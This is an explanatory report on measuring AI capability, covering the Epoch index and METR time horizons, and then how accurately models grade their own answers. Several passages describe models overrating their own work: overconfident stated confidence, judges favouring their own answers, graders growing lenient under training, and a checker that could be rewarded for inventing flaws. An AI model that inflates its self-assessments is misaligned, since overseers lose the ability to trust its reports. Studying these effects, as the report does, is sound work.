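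A single number for capability is also a simplification. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation still explained 81% of the variation on average.

On the index, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not force the trend to be regular.

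More recent analyses find that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible trend lines by how well they predicted later releases. On the index, METR's time horizon (explained below) and a combined mathematics scale, the best fit used one line for older models and another for reasoning models, which made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI points out that the first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models most directly because a computer can easily check the answers.

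METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar estimate for the past year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index has also been about twice as fast since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this.

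### METR's time horizon

An index value of 150 means little to someone who hasn't used the models. METR's time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, the time a person needs to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. Typically, about four software engineers make timed attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then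 attempts the tasks several times without help.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the model's chance of success. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the time horizon h is 2^(α/β). Substituting h back in gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β × ( log₂(h) − log₂(t) )

This is again the formula of item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the human time as difficulty. Here difficulty comes from timing people on the tasks, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the models' scores.

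METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. That ratio determines the whole curve for a model with a 50% horizon of five hours. The model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, half of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks. It would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half.

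A 99% horizon is hard to measure because it would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model would reach 99% at any length, and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

### How robust are the horizons?

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using more tasks. The long-run figure stayed the same, but the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models were the same, so the changes came mainly from the choice of tasks and from chance.

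Estimates of how long the tasks take people are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis to include the uncertainty in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

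An error that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount, as METR's formula assumes. They allowed the relation between time and difficulty to be a curve instead of a straight line, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.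 Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's formula did.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to repeat the analysis on questions about videos, where human time had little correlation with the models' success.

### When the tasks run out

To measure a 50% horizon well, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails about half the time. The strongest models in early 2026 passed most of METR's tasks, even the long ones, so their 95% intervals were very wide. The first four rows of the table use METR's January figures. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

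| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 times |

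The upper end grows so fast because the estimate becomes an extrapolation. Suppose the longest tasks take 30 hours and a model passes 8 out of 10 of them. With the slope in the earlier example, its 50% horizon is 150 hours, five times longer than any task it attempted. If it passes 9 out of 10, the horizon is about 385 hours. If it passes all ten, those tasks set no upper limit on the horizon.

The result also depends more on the analyst's choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. Oddly, changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The curve has one slope for all task lengths, and perfect results on short tasks make it steeper, so it drops to 50% success at a shorter task length.

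Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between time and difficulty may not stay linear. For a model, 100-hour tasks might be barely harder than 30-hour tasks, or much harder. Any extrapolated time horizon depends on an assumption about how much harder the longer tasks are.

Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

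Cost is the main obstacle to building a suite of longer tasks. To time two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, testers would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. All of GPQA cost around a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024. If horizons double every 131 days, the human time needed per task grows about sevenfold in a year. Writing and timing the tasks also takes months, so models may saturate the new suite before it is finished.

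METR's public time-horizon chart stopped in May 2026 with Claude Mythos and resumed on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, although models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The longer tasks extend the top of the scale, but any error in their estimated human times causes an error in the horizons.

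Without an upper bound, safety evaluators have had to rely on other kinds of evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for one danger threshold, the company used a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who judged that the model could not fully replace an entry-level remote colleague. By the autumn, METR also had little test evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one task, a race to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic's staff said in a questionnaire and an interview.

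### Do these scales measure amounts of capability?

Some critics accept that benchmark results rank models correctly, but deny that they show how much better one model is than another. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50% better.

Item response theory does not solve this problem, because the spacing of its scale comes from an assumption. Suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could replace each ability and each difficulty with e raised to that power, and rewrite the formula to use the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of the difference. The three models would then have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and progress that had looked steady would appear to accelerate. Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so we cannot use test results to choose between them.

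The Epoch index and the time horizon differ in much this way. The index has risen roughly in a straight line for long periods and the horizon exponentially, but the logarithm of the horizon tracks the index closely. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting one into the other gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

Treating hours as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. The estimated horizon rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which would mean that AI gained more capability in that time than in its entire previous history. Human working time plausibly rises exponentially with difficulty. A person who recalls 7 × 8 in a second might need weeks with a textbook to solve one problem from a graduate exam. Exponential growth in the horizon could then correspond to steady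 growth in ability.

The critics also doubt that the two scales confirm each other. Test makers write items that separate current models, so the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the new reasoning models. In the index, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its short ones. If so, both scales could show an acceleration in 2024 partly because the tests changed.

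Ho and colleagues found that the index predicts the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. A number that predicts results on other tests is useful even if its units are arbitrary. But this result is only partial evidence against the charge of shared distortion, because both scales draw heavily on coding and reasoning.

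The time horizon has another advantage, which is that it gives a prediction anyone can check without a theory of capability. This model should complete about half of new tasks of the same kind that take a person five hours. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also shows that researchers can find and correct distortions within the scale, such as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Many practical questions can be answered without units of capability. If a company's model reaches in September the level that a rival's reached in March, the company is six months behind. Stretching the scale changes neither that gap nor the date on which models first pass a given threshold. The critics' objection applies much more strongly to claims about speed. "Capabilities are advancing twice as fast" is true of the index, but the ratio could be quite different on another scale that fits the scores equally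 well.

Models' performance at work so far gives reason for caution about reading the scales literally. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because internal work is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. In November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, a trial that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard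 it expects of an employee.

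## How accurately do models grade their own answers?

Every score discussed so far came from an answer key, a grading program or a human expert. All three get more expensive as tasks get harder. A model that could reliably grade its own work would avoid much of that cost.

"Self-grading" can mean that a model states how confident it is in an answer, checks the answer for errors, or scores it against a list of criteria.

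### Three ways to mark one answer

Suppose a model has to find every real number x for which √(x + 6) = x. It squares both sides to get x + 6 = x², rearranges this to (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, and answers that x is 3 or −2. Only 3 is correct. Squaring both sides introduced −2 as a false solution, which the model should have rejected because √(−2 + 6) is 2, not −2.

A model states its confidence by adding a figure such as "95% sure" to its answer, usually without working through the problem again. One wrong answer doesn't show that the figure is wrong, since a model that is 95% sure should be wrong one time in twenty, so the figure can only be tested over many answers. A model is calibrated if about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels.

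When the model checks its finished solution, substituting both numbers into the original equation shows that −2 fails. If it rereads the algebra instead, it may accept −2, because each line follows from the one before.

The model needs a rubric, or list of criteria, to award marks. A rubric for this problem might give one mark each for squaring correctly, solving the quadratic and rejecting −2. The answer doesn't reject −2, so it deserves two out of three. The last criterion makes the marking easy because it identifies the error, but whoever wrote it had to know the solution. If the criterion is just "a complete and rigorous solution", the model has to find the error itself and may miss it and award full marks.

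### Why checking can be easier than solving

Substituting two numbers into an equation takes less work than solving it. The difference is larger for a Sudoku, where filling the grid can take a long search but checking it only means looking for repeated numbers.

Grading factual answers is different, because there is nothing to calculate. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare it to recognising a name on a list, which people find easier than recalling the name. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer but accepted the old one as correct too.

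A model tends to miss its own errors because it checks an answer with the same knowledge that produced it. A second look will often catch a slip, such as a miscopied sign, but a model that applied a wrong rule the first time will probably apply it again. The strongest models' errors may usually be of this second kind, since GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same questions every time in Kelly and colleagues' reliability test.

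### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave it a precise definition. The model answers each question many times, scores its own answers and keeps the ones it scores highest. Then

gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

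If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of those it keeps when grading them are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the model graded at random, the gap would be zero.

A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most 1 point. Song and colleagues add that its few errors are likely to be subtle, so gaining even that point may require a very strong checker. They therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 10 out of 40 points, or 25%.

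They sampled 128 answers per question from models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The table shows their results for three Qwen-2 models of different sizes. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
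| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On small Sudoku puzzles, the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by filtering its own answers. The smaller models gained nothing, although checking a grid is simple in principle. On trivia, no model gained as much as a point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the fact or doesn't, so checking the answer adds no information.

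Davidson and colleagues did find a gap between recognising and stating facts, perhaps because they gave the models a correct statement and a corrupted one, while Song and colleagues had the models choose among their own answers. A model already rates its own wrong answer as likely, so that answer should be harder to reject than an error from outside. Davidson and colleagues also found that the gap depends on how much the training data covers a fact. They tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers going back to 2002. The models could neither state nor recognise facts with very little coverage, and could do both with a lot of coverage. They were better at recognising facts than stating them only when coverage was between these extremes.

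Song and colleagues also had models check one another. For a given checker, the gap shrank as the model that wrote the answers got stronger, because its errors were harder to detect. The best available model is therefore the hardest to check, and there is no stronger model to check it. When models graded their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

### How far to trust a stated confidence

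Early results on confidence were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then asked them whether each answer was true or false. They used the probability the model assigned to "True", which a developer can read directly from the model, rather than the word it wrote. With examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated, and larger models did better.

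Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that the models tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question first helped. In the equation example, an attempt that gave only x = 3 would have cast doubt on −2.

Most users see only the confidence figure that a model writes out, which can differ considerably from these internal probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied. This signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the written figure, and adjusting the latter to match it made the written confidence more accurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the excess confidence to a small set of internal components and suggests that training a raw language model to be an assistant may increase overconfidence.

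Results for current models vary widely. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the average correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for other models. But a high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence. A model that is right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time when it states 80%, 90% and 100% has a perfect correlation but is always 10 points too confident.

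*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that use tools to answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with accuracy. A model's stated confidence may therefore be useful on familiar exam questions but useless on an unusual task.

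*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 private questions using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester, but several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a guesser that picks answers at random and states the true odds of being right.

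On a saturated test, calibration alone is of little use. A model that gets 980 out of 1,000 answers right and states 98% confidence in each one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the 20 wrong answers.

### From failed self-correction to self-checked proofs

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes scored lower after trying.

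A model that is already accurate can lower its score by checking its own answers. Suppose a check leads a model to fix half of its wrong answers and spoil 4% of its right ones. A model that starts at 60% gains 20 points and loses 2.4, while one that starts at 95% gains 2.5 points and loses 3.8. The more accurate a model already is, the lower its rate of false alarms must be for checking to raise its score.

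Later studies were more optimistic. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that self-correction works if the prompt doesn't push the model towards changing its answer and the randomness in its output is switched off. But the study covered only four models, relied heavily on one set of common-sense questions and gave no error bars. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning and found that the models could often recover, even without special training in reasoning. An inserted error is easier to notice than one of the model's own misconceptions, so this is only partial evidence that models can find their own mistakes.

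The clearest change came when developers trained models specifically to check themselves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) deals with mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. Its rubric gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Before training in self-checking, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate checking model easily found flaws.

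Shao and colleagues trained that checking model on proofs that mathematicians had scored, rewarding it more the closer its score came to theirs. The checker could still be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. They closed this loophole by training another model to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score.

They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the checker's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. The table shows the reward for a correctly formatted response, assuming the self-assessment gets full marks for its reasoning whenever the score it gives is right.

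| Proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure pays better than hiding it, and fixing the flaw before submitting pays best.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write better ones, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and when it failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

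This is good evidence that training can make a model a much better judge of its own proofs. Some other results are weaker evidence. For example, on a set of Olympiad candidate problems, the proofs the model rated best scored well above its average, but the marks came from the checking model, which the proof-writing model had been trained to satisfy. The method also started from thousands of competition problems and a set of expert marks, and many other kinds of work lack comparable data.

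### How much of a high self-awarded mark is deserved?

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to mark its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found significant self-preference in GPT-4. But the strongest model in a comparison may rank its own answers first because they are the best.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate merit from bias by adding outside judges. They combine the verdicts of three strong models into a "gold judgment" and define

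DBG score = share of wins the judge gives itself − share of wins the gold judgment gives it

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated itself. It awarded itself 52.3% of the wins, while the gold judgment gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen slightly favored itself.

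Small models had much higher DBG scores. With Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent, Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 14 billion. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. However, the gold judgment agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs. With 500 questions per comparison, chance typically moves a DBG score by about 2 points, so the larger models' scores may be noise.

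Large DBG scores have a different problem, because a model can get one without favoring its own answers. Suppose a very weak model judges its answers against a strong model's and deserves to win 5% of the time. If it can't tell good answers from bad and picks winners at random, it gives itself 50% of the wins, so its DBG score is 45 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They measure how often a judge votes for its own answer on questions where that answer was the worse one. Then they replace it with another model's losing answer to the same question and measure again. Since the question and the outcome are the same, voting more often for its own answer is a sign of self-preference.

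They applied this control to data from four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. The rest reflected how the judges graded bad answers to hard questions, regardless of their source. The table shows results for the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to an assistant. The third column is calculated from the other two.

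| Model size | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's votes are almost random. The largest model makes far fewer mistakes, but its mistakes favour its own answers more than twice as often as they favour another model's. Larger models are thus better judges of their own work but also show more self-preference. Chen and colleagues' measure combined these two effects, and the improvement in judgment was the larger one.

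The average is 10.4%, but individual results vary widely. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points on MMLU, while GPT-4 had an excess of −18 points on news summaries, meaning it graded its own answers more harshly than others'. Some of these figures are based on few cases because strong models give few wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on MATH-500, for example, comes from only 20 questions.

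### Marking against a rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favor their own answers when the criteria are precise. Twelve judges decided whether answers met individual requirements that a program could also check. A typical requirement on IFEval is that a text contain no commas. On LiveCodeBench, each requirement is that code pass a particular test. The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly passed an answer on a requirement it had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

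On IFEval, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two of the twelve were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 had the highest share of correct verdicts of any judge, 97%, despite its high ratio. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. Models that are good at coding make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explains only part of the effect.

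The grading criteria in HealthBench, the test based on health conversations, are partly a matter of opinion. GPT-5 overrated itself on this test by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of five other models, after adjusting for how strictly it grades in general. The smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 11 points, and the larger Llama model did not overrate itself. The criteria have no answer key, so the true errors could be larger or smaller. But 4 points is more than the gap between the top models on many tests.

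### Does greater capability reduce the bias?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared 20 models and concluded that more capable models are often no less biased toward their own answers. Two other models scored answers to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model made it both times. From how often a model chose its own answer, they subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

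Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers most, choosing them in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

The study's numbers are compatible with those from studies that find a small bias, although the findings can seem to conflict. The average across the 20 models is less than 2 points in favour of a model's own answers, because the positive and negative biases nearly cancel. The biases behind Roytburg and colleagues' small average vary similarly, so a low average is no reason to trust a particular judge.

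Yang and colleagues' data don't establish the link their introduction draws between stronger capabilities and larger bias. The researchers also measured how often each model recognised the clearly better of two answers. The correlation between this skill and self-preference, calculated from their figures, is about 0.17, and with 20 models any correlation below about 0.44 could easily be chance. Capability therefore seems to predict little about the direction or size of a model's bias.

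Some of the apparent bias may be a real difference in quality, because the two scoring models typically differed by 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. However, human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also can't remove every effect of a judge's taste. A judge that scores long answers higher, whoever wrote them, will appear to favor its own answers if they are long.

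Kimi K2 Thinking got a perfect score on the law-school admission test but recognised the clearly better answer in only 51 of 100 pairs, no better than chance. The set-up may have lowered its score, since the prompt required a single letter as the verdict and the model is built to reason at length.

### Where the bias comes from

One proposed reason that models favour their own answers is familiar wording. A language model tends to assign high probability to text it wrote. If a judge treats predictable wording as a sign of quality, it will favour its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

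Judges may favour their own answers because they recognise them, as well as because they find the wording predictable. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, note that frontier models can pick out their own answers even without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, as both explanations predict. But the bias could return when paraphrasing removed all the stylistic cues, so wording can't be the whole cause. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own answers than to how predictable their wording was. That is a correlation, and strong models may be better at recognition and more biased for separate reasons.

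Shared errors are the third candidate. A model that failed to reject −2 in the equation example will probably pass both its own answer and another model's answer with the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues don't count this as self-preference, and their control removes it, but it still inflates the marks a model gives itself. Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own worse answer 22.3% of the time, and nearly half of those votes would remain if it had no self-preference.

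*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy, and that their judging gets worse by a larger margin on questions they answered wrongly.

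## Can a rise in self-graded scores show a rise in capability?

When each version of a model marks its own answers, the grader changes along with the model, so the score can rise just because the newer version marks more leniently. Testers can rule this out by marking both versions against the same answer key, so that a higher score comes from the newer version's answers or from chance.

### Three models that grade themselves

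Two rates describe a grader: t is the share of right answers it passes, and f is the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect grader has a t of 100% and an f of 0%. If a share θ of a model's answers is right, then

reported score = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f

The table applies this to three invented models.

| | Answers that are right | Right answers it passes (t) | Wrong answers it passes (f) | Self-graded score |
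|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 95% | 30% | 82% |
| Newer model | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Strict model | 90% | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The older model earns 76 points from its right answers and 6 from its wrong ones. The newer model earns 76 and 12, so its score is six points higher although it answers no more questions correctly. The strict model makes half as many mistakes as the older one but gets the same self-graded score.

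Real models do grade their own work too generously. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model graded its own feedback on students' programming answers, it gave higher marks than human experts did. Training can also make f rise over time, because rewarding a model for every answer that a grader passes also rewards wrong answers that convince the grader.

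The maximum score on a self-graded test also depends on how leniently the model grades. A model that answers every question correctly scores t, so the strict model could never score above 90% without becoming more lenient. A model that passes every answer scores 100%, however bad its answers are.

### Correcting for the grader

Anyone who knows t and f can solve the equation for the true share of right answers:

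true rate = (reported − f) / (t − f)

This gives (82 − 30)/65 = 80% for the older model, (88 − 60)/35 = 80% for the newer one, and (82 − 10)/80 = 90% for the strict one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Experts have to mark a sample of answers by hand to estimate t and f. Reusing those two rates for later models can make the error worse. In the example, correcting the newer model's score with the older model's rates gives (88 − 30)/65, or 89%, so the false gain grows from six points to nine.

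*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem with real models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones; t − f was only 9 points for Gemma's answers, compared with 38 for Qwen's.

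Near the ceiling, the correction can fail even when t and f are measured on the model being tested. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and, when grading itself, passes 95% of its right answers (t) and 30% of its wrong ones (f). Its self-graded score is then 94.35%. Experts who mark 300 of its answers would find about three wrong ones. If the model had passed one of those three, the 95% Wilson interval for f would run from 6% to 79%.

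| Wrong answers passed, out of three | Estimate of f | Corrected accuracy, if t is known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 67% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 113% |

The implied error rate in the second-last row is more than three times that in the first, even though the accuracies look close together. Besides the impossible value in the last row, the formula can also produce negative rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula with a classifier that reported similarity in 3.2% of dissimilar pairs, so the paper sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate is below 3.2%.

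Errors in t do even more damage here. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

variance = ( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁ ) / (t − f)²

where r is the reported score, n is the number of answers the grader marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the experts' sample. Even if n is unlimited, the standard error in the example is about 2 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about t. Simply counting the right answers among the experts' 300 has a standard error of 0.6 points. The experts would get a better estimate by ignoring the model's grades altogether.

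Checking whether a new model has become more lenient also requires experts to check many more answers when scores are near the ceiling. Detecting a rise in f from 30% to 60% with 80% power takes about 40 wrong answers from each model. To find that many, experts would have to check about 200 answers from a model that is 80% right and about 4,000 from a model that is 99% right. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the number of runs needed to measure rare failures, in one case by a factor of 156, by sampling more often where failures are likely. However, the method generates problems from templates, and most expert exams have no templates to generate them from.
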